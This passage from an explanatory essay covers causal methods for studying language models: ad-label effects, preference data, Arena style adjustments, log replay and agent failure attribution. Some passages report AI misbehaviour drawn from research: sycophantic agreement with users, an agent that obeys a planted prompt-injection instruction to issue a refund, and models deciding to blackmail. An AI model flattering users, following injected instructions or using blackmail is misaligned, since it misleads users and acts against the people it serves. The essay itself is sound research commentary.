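*Causal Value Attribution of Marketing Labels in LLM-Generated Ads* (You, Jiang and Zheng, 2026) applied the deconfounder itself to text written by a language model, using the records of a Chinese marketing agency. The agency's experts choose labels such as "oil control" or "co-branded campaign", and a language model writes an advertisement from them. The goal was to estimate how much each label adds to the number of people who like, comment on or save the ad.

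### From labels to text to engagement

The data cover 29,177 ads for foundation and similar make-up, posted on the social media platform Xiaohongshu between June 2024 and September 2025. Each ad has an average of 11 out of 72 possible labels. Users never see the labels, so a label can affect engagement only through the text. An analyst who adjusted for the full text would therefore find no effect of any label. You et al. adjust only for the part of a language model's representation of the text that the labels don't predict, which can include details such as an anecdote about a 12-hour day at the office.

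The agency recorded each ad's posting time, the brand's popularity and the follower count of the influencer who posted it. It did not record the campaign's budget, which could affect both the choice of several labels and the attention the ad receives. To capture such shared confounders, the study fits a factor model with 12 hidden factors to the labels. The model scored 0.72 on Wang and Blei's predictive check, well above their threshold of 0.1.

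A neural network then takes in the text, the labels, the recorded variables and the substitute confounder. It learns a compressed version of the labels, which it uses to reconstruct the text and predict engagement. The method estimates a label's effect on one ad by switching the label on or off in this compressed version, letting the change spread to related labels, and comparing the predicted engagement before and after. Averaged over campaigns, "skin beautifying" raised likes by 18.4% and "promotional campaigns" by 16.6%, while "male audience" lowered saves by 16.7%.

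You and colleagues prove their main result for a version that recodes each label from 0 or 1 to one of two other numbers and takes 12 weighted sums. The substitute is then a linear function of the labels, as in the linear deconfounder, so a linear regression can't fully separate the two. With the 12 sums held fixed, the 72 labels can still vary in 60 directions. The regression can estimate effects only along those directions, and switching a single label will usually change the sums. The proof requires the labels to vary given the true confounders, rather than given the substitute, which is the gap that Imai and Jiang noticed in the original theory.

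The neural network returns a single answer, but that answer depends partly on the network's design and penalties. Predictive accuracy is little help in judging it. The error in predicting engagement was 0.0330 for the full model and 0.0339 for an earlier model without the deconfounder. The error was lowest, at 0.0302, when the researchers removed the layer that links the labels to one another, but they consider that version's causal estimates invalid.

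### A limit on single-cause confounding

Unlike Wang and Blei, You and colleagues allow for single-cause confounders. Their example is a cartoon character whose popularity leads marketers to choose the co-branding label and also attracts readers. They prove that, with high probability, the combined error in the labels' effects is at most

c(1 + √(M/n) + √(M/K))

where M is the number of hidden factors, n the number of ads and K the number of labels. The 1 represents single-cause confounding, and it doesn't shrink as the data grow. With c = 0.17, the limit is 0.17 × (1 + 0.02 + 0.41) = 0.243.

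The average effect of a label is about 0.081, a third of that limit. The limit applies to all 72 errors together, so they can't all be that large, but a single-cause confounder could concentrate the error on one label and reverse the sign of its effect. The limit also depends on c, which in the theorem reflects how strong the single-cause confounders are, and that strength can't be determined from the labels. The researchers set c to 0.17 based on the average estimated effect, the unexplained variance and the improvement in fit, all calculated from the confounded data.

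The next diagnostic is based on Emily Oster's sensitivity measure, which Diegert, Masten and Poirier found unreliable when recorded and unrecorded variables are correlated. It uses the change in the estimates when the substitute enters the regression to gauge how far an omitted confounder could move them. The resulting range was 0.033 wide, and to pass it only had to be narrower than 0.486, which is twice the limit and six times the average effect. The substitute contains only what the labels have in common, so its influence on the estimates is weak evidence of how far the popularity of a cartoon character could move them.

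### A simulation with known effects

The true effects of the advertising labels are unknown, so the study also includes a simulation. It uses 4,000 biographies of fictional politicians, written by a language model. Keywords determine which of five attributes each biography has: elite education, political experience, military experience, business experience and public service. The researchers generated a rating for each candidate from these attributes, three confounders shared among the attributes, and a fourth confounder that affects only military experience. They ran 50 simulations at each of four strengths of the fourth confounder.

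Their model had the lowest average bias of all the methods at every strength. The next best was GPI, an existing method that also adjusts for a language model's representation of the text.

| Strength of the single-cause confounder | Reduction in bias compared with GPI | 95% intervals containing the true effect | The same for GPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6% | 52% | 32% |
| Weak | 23.6% | 36% | 32% |
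| Equal to the shared confounding | 17.3% | 32% | 52% |
| Twice the shared confounding | 34.6% | 72% | 60% |

The intervals should contain the true effect 95% of the time, but they did so only 32% to 72% of the time, even though the simulation met most of the method's assumptions. The narrow intervals for the real labels, such as 18.0% to 18.8% for the effect of "skin beautifying" on likes, are therefore hard to believe. Military experience, the attribute with its own confounder, was the hardest for every method. You and colleagues conclude that their method's advantage narrows as single-cause confounding comes to dominate, but the bias figures don't always follow that pattern, since the advantage over GPI was largest in the last row.

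The simulation was also easier than the advertising problem, where the text of an ad may contain little information about its budget. The researchers calculated all four confounders from the biographies themselves, using cues such as a prominent family, the length of the text or phrases like "public safety". They withheld these scores from every method, but their model and GPI both used representations of the same text, which probably contain much of the information in the scores.

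Five attributes are also too few to reveal three shared confounders in a linear factor model. Zheng and colleagues' condition requires at least eight. The improvement may therefore have come mostly from reading the text. The simulation didn't test the model without the deconfounder, so it can't show how much the substitute confounder contributed.

### What the advertising experiment tested

For the experiment, the researchers chose 30 foundation ads at random and had the same language model write four versions of each. One version used the original labels. For the other three, senior marketers, the new model and the earlier model without a deconfounder each changed up to five labels. The researchers then recruited 120 users of the platform, assigned each at random to one of the four conditions, and counted how often they chose to like, comment on or save the ads.

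The new model's label sets raised total engagement by 32.7% over the original sets (p = 0.005) and did about as well as the marketers' sets (p = 0.93). The earlier model's sets did not do significantly better than the originals (p = 0.31).

This is good evidence that the recommendations were useful, though weaker than the p-values suggest. The tests treat the 30 ads as independent observations, but the researchers randomised people. If one group happened to include several people who like almost everything, the scores of all its ads would rise together.

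The experiment also provides only indirect evidence for the deconfounder. You et al. attribute the earlier model's poor results to its failure to adjust for hidden confounders, but they don't report a direct test between the two models. The statistics they report imply that such a test would give a p-value of roughly 0.03 to 0.08, above their threshold of 0.0125. None of the four versions used labels chosen by ordinary regression, which might have recommended many of the same changes.

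Even a flawless experiment of this kind would measure only the combined effect of the labels in a recommended set, because the set changes several things at once, like the coding assistant's "careful mode" switch. The agency can still use the set, but it can't tell which label to pay for or reuse elsewhere, which the study was meant to find out.

Testing every combination of labels is infeasible, as You et al. say, but estimating each label's average effect doesn't require it. The agency could switch each label on or off independently at random, so that every ad helps to estimate all 72 effects. It would have to exclude contradictory pairs, such as premium pricing and good value for money, and detecting small effects would still take many ads.

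### Human preferences and the problem of correctness

Many more studies use records of human preferences, in which a person compares two responses to the same prompt and picks one. These studies regress the choice on recorded differences between the responses, without inferring a substitute confounder. The pairing removes some of the confounding found in ordinary logs. Both responses answer the same person about the same task, so a hard task or an impatient user can't by itself make one win. The responses may still differ in unrecorded ways, especially in quality.

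An influential early example concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI assistants to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked whether human preferences encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a set of preference data that Anthropic had collected to train its models. GPT-4 judged which response in each pair was more truthful, more polite, more in line with the user's beliefs, and so on, for 23 features in all. Each feature φ_i is 1 if response A has more of it, −1 if response B does, and 0 if neither does. The model is a Bayesian logistic regression:

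P(A preferred) = σ(Σ_i α_i φ_i)

where σ is the logistic function, and a prior on the effects α_i pulls weak ones towards zero. A difference in one feature, with the others equal, changed the probability of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points from an even 50%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

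"With the others equal" refers only to the recorded features, as GPT-4 judged them. Users' beliefs are often correct, so the response that agrees is often also the better answer. The regression includes truthfulness, but if GPT-4 sometimes misjudges it, the regression will attribute some of the effect of being right to agreement. Suppose users are right in 70% of conversations, and raters prefer the agreeing response 65% of the time when the user is right and 45% when the user is wrong. Overall, raters prefer it 59% of the time, which looks like a preference for flattery even though they slightly prefer to see false beliefs corrected.

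Sharma and colleagues checked for hidden confounding by leaving out each recorded feature in turn. The estimates changed, but matching the user's beliefs stayed near the top of the ranking, though sounding authoritative sometimes ranked higher. The result therefore doesn't depend on having recorded any one of the 23 features. The check is less informative about a confounder that GPT-4 can't judge well.

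*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) separated the two cases by re-examining HH-RLHF and two other datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data can contain "localized agreement pressure", whose size and direction depend on the claim, the user, the subject and how the data were collected. The overall association found in 2023 still stands, but it no longer supports the simple claim that raters reward flattery everywhere.

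### Length, formatting and tone

Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and vote for one. Its ranking comes from a logistic regression with one coefficient per model. Its operators worried that some models were winning through presentation, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the regression: the differences between the two responses in length and in the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages. The table gives the coefficients on a normalised scale.

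| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Leaving out length more than triples the apparent effect of lists, because responses with lists tend to be longer. A feature missing from all three regressions could distort the coefficient for length in the same way. LMSYS gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes a response longer and may also make it more accurate. The model coefficients account for each model's average quality, but not for differences among the same model's responses, which may be longer when there is more useful information to include.

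The adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th in the ranking, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. If longer answers win partly because they are more complete, the adjustment partly penalises models for being helpful. LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting to test this.

The site's operators, now called Arena, later added emojis and tone to the regression and warned that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative responses beat them 54% of the time. Arena suspects that the second result comes from users who ask the model to insult them for fun. Such a request makes a harsh response more likely to appear and more likely to win. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but pairs with a very negative response come disproportionately from these requests,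 so we can infer little from the 54% about how harsh responses would do on other prompts.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

A list of features drawn up in advance may miss the ones that matter. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a sparse autoencoder to find features. This small neural network describes the difference between two responses with a few active features out of many, here about four out of 32. A language model then describes each feature in words. The researchers applied the method to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers because correctness might dominate the choices there. This reduces one important source of confounding but limits the findings to more subjective conversations.

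The table shows some of the changes in win rate associated with a feature, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
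| Community Alignment | Gives actionable steps | +17 |

Movva and colleagues estimate the association of each of the many features separately, adjusting only for length. This may help explain why formatting appears so important in their results, although LMSYS found it minor once length was included. Unlike the LMSYS regression, theirs has no coefficient for each model, so if better models use more headings and lists, the estimate for formatting also reflects those models' quality. The two studies also measured formatting differently and used different prompts.

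The sustainability figure is open to a similar doubt. In Community Alignment, a single model was prompted to write four responses reflecting diverse values. A response that stresses sustainability when the user hasn't asked about it may lose because it is less relevant, whatever the user thinks of the environment.

Estimated preferences also depend on who is choosing. Raters in HH-RLHF preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, while Arena's voters strongly disliked refusals and often favoured toxic content instead. In Community Alignment, giving each annotator separate weights for subjective features improved predictions of their choices. A single coefficient therefore averages over people with different preferences, and it would change with the mix of people even if each person's preferences stayed the same.

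Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure that any of the features affects people's choices, but that a feature doesn't have to be causal for a model to learn it. If refusals lose most of their comparisons, a model trained on the votes may learn to refuse less, whatever the voters' reasons were. The association can therefore be more useful than the causal effect to a developer who wants to predict what a model will learn from a dataset. But the developer still can't tell from the association which of several correlated features the model will learn.

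### Following up with interventions

Movva and colleagues tested one such prediction by relabelling the harmful examples that their anti-refusal feature had picked out in the Arena data. Training on the corrected labels improved safety by 37% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for models that score responses, without reducing overall performance. This establishes that the labels on those examples affected the trained model, which a developer needs to know before cleaning a dataset, but not why people voted as they did.

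Sharma and colleagues also followed their regression with interventions, which gave less clear results. They generated 32 responses to each prompt and used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best from progressively larger subsets. As the subsets grew, the chosen responses became less likely to change an answer to fit the user's suggestion or to repeat the user's mistakes. Both forms of sycophancy should have increased if the preference model mainly rewarded agreement. The responses were still more sycophantic than those the same preference model picked when prompted to value truthfulness.

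During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat the user's mistakes and to give kinder feedback on work the user liked. Some sycophancy was present before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed too. A positive coefficient for agreement was a poor guide to what optimisation would do, because selecting for preferred responses changes truthfulness and many other features at once.

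The study's most direct test used prompts about 266 common misconceptions and compared responses that endorsed the mistake with responses that corrected it. The preference model chose the endorsement over a bare correction 95% of the time. But each endorsement was the one that another preference model had scored most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts, and the bare corrections gave no explanation, so the comparison can't separate the effect of agreement from the effects of detail and polish. The model usually chose corrections that explained the error over the endorsement, but it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time for the hardest misconceptions.

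Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they couldn't look up the facts. Their errors show that a persuasive falsehood can fool a rater, which is a different mechanism from a user liking agreement. The regression on 15,000 pairs could not have distinguished these mechanisms.

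## What changes when the model can be run again?

An analyst who wants to know how a feature affects the model's output, rather than how people later judge that output, can often avoid confounding by changing a stored input and running the model again. This takes far less compute than the retraining needed to test a training choice.

In the coding assistant's log, developers pasted stack traces mostly for hard tasks, and hard tasks failed more often. The company can delete the trace from each of the 400 prompts that contain one, run the assistant on both versions, and run the same tests on the resulting patches. Each task is equally hard with and without its trace, so difficulty can't account for a difference in failure rates, even if the company never recorded difficulty or thought of it.

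Replay also lets the company test combinations that the log lacks. For example, it can include the "careful mode" request to run the tests without the mode's other three additions, or write all twenty signs of difficulty into the prompts for easy tasks.

This works if the output depends only on the stored input and on chance:

M = g(X, ε)

Here M is the output, X is everything the model receives, and ε is the randomness in the model's sampling. Because ε is independent of the user and the task, repeated runs on an edited input show the distribution of outputs that the edit would produce in use.

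### When the stored input is incomplete

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a bare language model as stateless but defines an agent partly by a memory that it updates after each interaction. Suppose the coding assistant's memory holds the details of last week's crash. In use, deleting the stack trace from a prompt would then make little difference. If the replay starts with an empty memory, the same deletion could make the assistant fail. The replay would then measure a real effect, but for an input that the assistant never received in use.

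The same problem arises if the log omits hidden instructions from the operator, or if a tool has changed, such as a web search that now returns different pages. If the operator has since replaced the model, a replay shows how the new version behaves. The company can check for these problems by running unedited inputs several times and comparing the results with the logged outputs. A systematic difference means that something has changed or is missing, but a match doesn't prove that the record is complete.

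Replay can regenerate one reply to a recorded conversation, but it can't show how the rest of the conversation would have gone. An edit that changes the assistant's first reply would probably also have changed the developer's next message, and no log contains that changed message.

Within these limits, replay is already used at large scale. In June 2026, OpenAI described deployment simulation, a procedure that replays past ChatGPT conversations with a new model before its release. Its researchers analysed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations and tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour, such as lying about tools. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the simulation predicted trends correctly 92% of the time. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, reports that the simulation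 substantially outperformed other forecasts for behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecasts depend on which conversations the researchers replay. In a follow-up using older public chats, OpenAI warned that these may not produce the same failures as current private use.

### Why replay can't supply a user's judgement

Tests can score a replayed patch automatically, but the company may want to know whether developers would approve of it, and no developer has seen it. Suppose half the developers are lenient and half are strict. One model writes short patches and another writes long ones. Lenient developers approve 80% of short patches and 90% of long ones, while strict developers approve 40% and 50%. Developers would approve 60% of patches if they all used the first model and 70% if they all used the second.

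Suppose developers instead choose their model, and 80% of those who pick the short-patch model are lenient while 80% of those who pick the other are strict. The log then shows 72% approval for short patches and 58% for long ones. Replaying the models can confirm what each one writes, but scoring the replayed patches with the logged ratings would bring the confounding back.

Jin and Syrgkanis therefore combine replay with a small experiment in which chance decides which model each user gets. Let x be the context, a the model and U the user's hidden state. Their theorem gives the value of model a in context x as

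q(x, a) = E[r*(x, M)], with M drawn from replays of model a on x

where r*(x, m) is the average rating that output m received in context x during the experiment. The theorem assumes that the choice of model affects the rating only through the output, so a model can't gain approval from its speed or its name. The proof uses five further assumptions in four steps:

1. Random assignment makes the choice of model unrelated to U. The theorem also assumes that, given the context and the model, the output is unrelated to U, which restricts it to stateless systems that answer once. Together, these two assumptions mean that lenient and strict developers are equally represented among the raters of short and long patches. The average rating r* is therefore a fair score.
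2. A given user must rate a given output in the same way in the experiment, in the log and after the intervention. The score from step 1 then applies outside the experiment. This would fail if people rated more carefully because they knew they were in a trial.
3. Replay must produce outputs with the same frequencies as real use, and the experiment must cover the outputs that replay produces. Averaging r* over the replayed outputs then gives q(x, a).
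4. The contexts in the experiment must represent the population of interest. Averaging q(x, a) over them gives the model's overall value.

In the example, short patches score 60% in the experiment and long patches score 70%. If replay shows that a third model writes short patches 30% of the time, its expected score is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 70 = 67%.

Random assignment alone identifies the values of the models that took part in the experiment, because users didn't choose which model to rate. Jin and Syrgkanis say that identification also requires replay, but their theorem covers only those models. Replay makes the estimates more precise. If 100 ratings cover 20 models, each model has only about five of its own, whereas the scoring rule can learn from all 100. However, real outputs almost never repeat word for word, so a statistical model has to generalise from the rated outputs to similar ones,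 and it may do so badly.

The proof does not use the log, because the users recorded in it chose which model to rate. But a log may hold thousands of ratings where an experiment has dozens, so it can still reduce the error in estimating r*.

### How much the log helped

Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways of using the log. One benchmark contained summaries that 20 systems had written of 48 difficult news articles, and a language model had scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. They simulated four types of user who weighted these qualities differently, and built both the logs and the experiments by sampling from the stored summaries. Each method then recommended a system for articles that were not in its data. The table shows regret, the average loss in score compared with the best choice, where scores run from 0 to 1.

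| Ratings used | 2,000 logged, 20 experimental | 2,000 logged, 200 experimental | 20,000 logged, 20 experimental | 20,000 logged, 200 experimental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 |
| Experiment only | 0.0170 | 0.0121 | 0.0140 | 0.0118 |
| Both, pooled | 0.0128 | 0.0128 | 0.0120 | 0.0120 |

The confounded log gave better results than 20 unbiased ratings and nearly as good results as 200. But these differences are small. The experiment-only method never uses the log, so its two results with 20 ratings, 0.0170 and 0.0140, presumably differ by chance. That difference is as large as most of the differences between methods.

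The log did worse when the researchers made ratings depend more on the qualities each type of user valued most and made them rise steeply near a threshold. Average regret was then 0.0376 for the experiment alone, 0.0423 for the pooled method and 0.0477 for the log alone. This makes sense because the more users disagree, the more it matters who gives a rating.

The log was again competitive with the experiment for estimating each system's average value. The log-only method, with 20,000 logged ratings, had a root mean squared error of 0.048, compared with 0.060 for the experiment-only method with 800 ratings. A third method, which used the log only to learn a compact description of the summaries and then learned the scores from the experiment, had an error of 0.019.

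That method did less well in the second benchmark, which used stored patches for real software issues. When the rating depended only on a patch's size, location and focus, the method's regret was 0.0039 lower than that of the log-only or pooled method, whichever was better. When the rating gave full weight to whether the patch fixed the issue, its regret was 0.0415 higher, because the description it had learned contained little information about correctness. The log-only method had the lowest regret in several settings, by as much as 0.0068, but the top two methods were within 0.0015 of each other in 20 of the 25 settings.

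A confounded log can be good enough for choosing a model, but the log's ratings alone aren't enough to tell when it is. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

### Finding the step that made an agent fail

When an agent fails after dozens of steps, developers want to know which step to fix, but the most visible mistake is often a consequence of an earlier one. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a browsing agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent its later steps trying unsuccessfully to recover.

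*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The third step does the harm, but it only carries out the decision made in the second.

Shah's software can intervene on a step in five ways: sample the step again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that point on. To find the cause of a failure, it keeps the earlier steps as recorded, samples one step again and lets the agent continue, then repeats this many times. This is a small randomised experiment in which the task and earlier history stay the same and chance determines the new step.

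The later steps have to run again too, because the recorded ones may no longer make sense. An agent that has decided against a refund shouldn't then issue one. But rerunning the later steps complicates the comparison between steps. Suppose the agent decides to refund half the time when it reads the planted instruction, and always carries out its decision.

| Step redrawn | Share of reruns in which the refund goes out |
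|---|---|
| Look up the order | 50% |
| Decide to refund | 50% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

The lookup has no influence on the refund, but it appears to matter as much as the decision because redrawing it gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose redrawing has an effect clearly different from zero, in this example the decision, and calls it the point of commitment.

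The step the rule selects can depend on the number of reruns. If the agent declined to issue the refund 3% of the time even after deciding to issue it, 20 reruns would be too few to distinguish that rate from zero. With several thousand, the effect would be clear, and the rule would select the issuing step instead.

Looking for a single responsible step may also be a mistake. In one of Shah's test cases, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each does so 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing both lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 points. Redrawing either one while holding the other fixed lowers it to 30%, so each step seems responsible for 70 points, and together they seem responsible for 140 points rather than 91.

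The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each step's contribution over the possible orders of adding the steps. Holding a step at its bad value adds 21 points to the failure rate if the other step is free to vary (from 9% to 30%) and 70 points if the other is also held at its bad value (from 30% to 100%). Each step's average is 45.5 points, and the two together account for the full 91-point rise from 9% to 100%. Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps and close to zero for an irrelevant third step.

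It also found the decisive step in a three-step test. But both tests used artificial processes with known answers, and Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools. A real agent may have sent an email or charged a card, which nobody can safely repeat hundreds of times.

### Repairs, chance and placebos

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a correction to a step instead of redrawing it at random. A language model proposes up to three small edits to each step of a failed run, and the later steps are rerun after each edit. A step counts as responsible if at least one edit turns failure into success.

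| Benchmark | Failed runs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 330 | 173 (52%) |
| Short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41%) |
| Difficult web questions | 146 | 32 (22%) |
| Medical web questions | 335 | 149 (44%) |
| Total | 1,299 | 555 (43%) |

Only the Python results come from running the repaired code. For the other three benchmarks, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a language model predicted whether the edited run would succeed. Bonagiri and colleagues audited 30 repairs from each web benchmark and judged 91% and 86% of the clear cases correct. The overall rate is approximate because the 523 successes and 488 failures reported for Python total 1,011, more than the stated 947 tasks.

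The model proposing the edits also saw the correct answer but was told not to use it directly. Removing the answer cut the success rate of proposals by 21 percentage points on the difficult web questions and by 6 points on the medical ones. The removal made almost no difference in mathematics, and it raised the success rate of the Python proposals by 6 points. Some edits on the web questions may therefore have worked by passing the answer to the agent, and the success of such an edit is only weak evidence that the original step caused the failure.

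Chance is a more general problem for such methods. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines an event's effect as the difference in outcome between the recorded run and a rerun without that event. But an agent that failed once might succeed on a second attempt with nothing changed. If unedited reruns succeed 20% of the time, testing three useless edits to an early step, with one rerun each, has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of producing at least one success, and the step would then be wrongly counted as responsible.

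A stricter threshold helps. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), the DoVer method accepts an intervention only if it succeeds in two of three replays, which would happen by chance about 10% of the time in this example. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses the agent's original action as a placebo. It restores the state before a step, then continues several times with the proposed replacement and several times with the original action. The difference in success rates is the evidence for the replacement.

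*ReplayRCA* acknowledges that even a repair that beats the placebo may not identify the original mistake. If an agent deletes a file at step 5, telling it at step 30 to restore the file may rescue the run, but step 30 didn't cause the failure.

### Reading the trace instead

Many researchers still attribute failures by having a language model read the finished run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this task, Who&When. The best early method identified the decisive step in its runs only about 14% of the time. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared newer methods on five sets of failed runs. Their own method, SOAP, uses the internal states of an open model as it reads the run. It passes evidence of later errors back to the earlier steps those errors seem to depend on.

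| Set of failed runs | GPT-4o, reading the whole run at once | ErrorProbe, the best GPT-4o method | SOAP with a 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically built agents | 15% | 39% | 48% |
| Who&When, hand-built agents | 7% | 22% | 34% |
| CORRECT-Error | 28% | 60% | 62% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 16% | 27% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 28% | 23% |

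All these models are much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so the table probably understates what reading a trace can achieve now. The figures also can't be compared directly with CausalFlow's 43%, because they measure agreement with a labelled step, while the 43% is how often some edit rescued a failed run.

The labels are another limitation, because if annotators chose the decisive step by reading the run, a model can match them perfectly and still be wrong about the cause. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this by replaying the start of a successful run and inserting an error. It has 12,326 labels made this way, though inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

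### The case for an executed counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading an agent's history can't by itself support a causal claim. In one safety benchmark, 84.9% of agents' unsafe actions followed an attack delivered through an external service's response, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way. The high share is therefore not evidence that agents are especially vulnerable to such responses. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for these attacks as for attacks through local files and memory. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data were consistent with a substantial effect in either direction.

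They propose a standard for claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. Researchers should restore the agent's state partway through the run, change only the part of the history that the explanation names, and let the same agent continue. Alternatively, they can use a cheaper method whose accuracy they have checked against such interventions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change:

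- correcting the errors in the history
- attributing the same words to a different source, such as the user instead of the agent
- substituting a harmless history of the same length
- inserting an error, an outdated value or a summary

These changes can separate explanations that look identical in a transcript. Suppose the coding assistant gets worse late in long sessions. If correcting its earlier mistakes restores its performance, those mistakes caused the decline, but if a harmless history of the same length lowers performance just as much, the cause was length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite an experiment in which models explicitly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the same words appeared to come from a user or a tool instead of the model itself.

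The standard also requires a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between unedited restored runs and the original. To test whether this is necessary, Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, using a fixed script in place of the agent. The five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

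The saved files were identical, but they omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Every copy restarted the sequence, so all five made the same error. Saving the position removed every divergence. In another environment, restoring the files had no effect until the researchers reset a database held in memory, and the software gave no warning.

It isn't clear how much such errors matter in practice. The final grade was the same in every comparison, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. A language model might react differently to a failed call, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test that. Neither of their measurements applies the full standard. They designed a larger experiment that would, but they have not yet run it.

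Their literature survey gives only a rough idea of current practice. Two language-model coders worked from summaries of 41 papers on agent failures. One counted 22 papers that altered the history or state during a run, and the other counted 13. The first found only one paper that restored a working state and continued with the same agent, and the second found three.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, none of the four comparable pairs of responses matched, while a model they ran themselves reproduced all 34 responses. For hosted models, the standard asks researchers to repeat both the live and the restored runs and show that the two sets of results agree within a margin set in advance.

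Restoring a run accurately shows only that a comparison starts from the right state. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) similarly doesn't conclude from matching observations that a proposed repair would be useful.

### Edits that would never occur in use

An edited history can also contradict the agent's environment. If the agent deleted a file and the researcher removes the deletion from the history, the file is still missing when the agent continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp say that measuring the full effect of the deletion requires restoring the state from before it, or changing the file and the history together.

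A subtler problem is that a model may ignore unnatural wording. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested how sentences in a model's written reasoning affected its decision to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Replacing a sentence had little effect when the new one was handwritten, came from another model, or was written by the same model in a different context. The model often ignored the new sentence or quickly reversed it. Replacements that the model generated at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and for some sentences they reduced blackmail or reporting by up to 100%.

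A researcher who tried only handwritten edits would have concluded that these sentences hardly mattered. Deleting a stack trace but leaving the words "see the trace below" could have the opposite effect and make the trace seem more important than it is, because the coding assistant might look for something that isn't there. Redrawing avoids awkward edits, but it tests only alternatives that the model already produces fairly often. If an agent makes the same mistake 99.9% of the time, redrawing that step will rarely show what would have happened without the mistake.

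Cost limits how much developers can rerun a model. Bonagiri and colleagues spent about $85 on their main experiments, or 15 cents per repair, but most of their tasks were short. Suppose a coding agent's failed run has 40 steps and a developer redraws each one 20 times, letting the agent continue to the end each time. Explaining that one failure would take 16,400 new steps, the equivalent of 410 complete runs.

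*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) edits the context at one decision and replays only that decision. This takes less computation than replaying the whole run and prevents unrelated changes later in the run from obscuring the result. But it shows only how the edit affects the next action. To learn whether that action made the run fail, the agent still has to be run to the end.

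## Can comparisons of existing models show which training choices matter?

To test how a training choice affected a model, developers would have to train the model again with that choice changed, not just replay an input. They can rarely afford this at the largest scale, so researchers often compare the benchmark scores of existing models, treating each model as one observation.

A usage log may hold millions of sessions, but only a hundred or so pretrained models have reasonably complete public records. König and colleagues point out that the data mix alone can have thousands of components, so researchers have to drop most features or assume a simple formula. Developers also tend to change the data, architecture and training method together between model generations, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

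### Confounding by release date

Suppose a researcher compares 20 models from 2021 with 20 from 2024. Two of the older models and 18 of the newer ones use a new architecture. The older models all score 40 on a benchmark and the newer ones all score 70, entirely because the newer models' developers used more training data that resembled the benchmark. Models with the new architecture average 67 and the others 43, a gap of 24 points, even though the architecture has no effect on the score.

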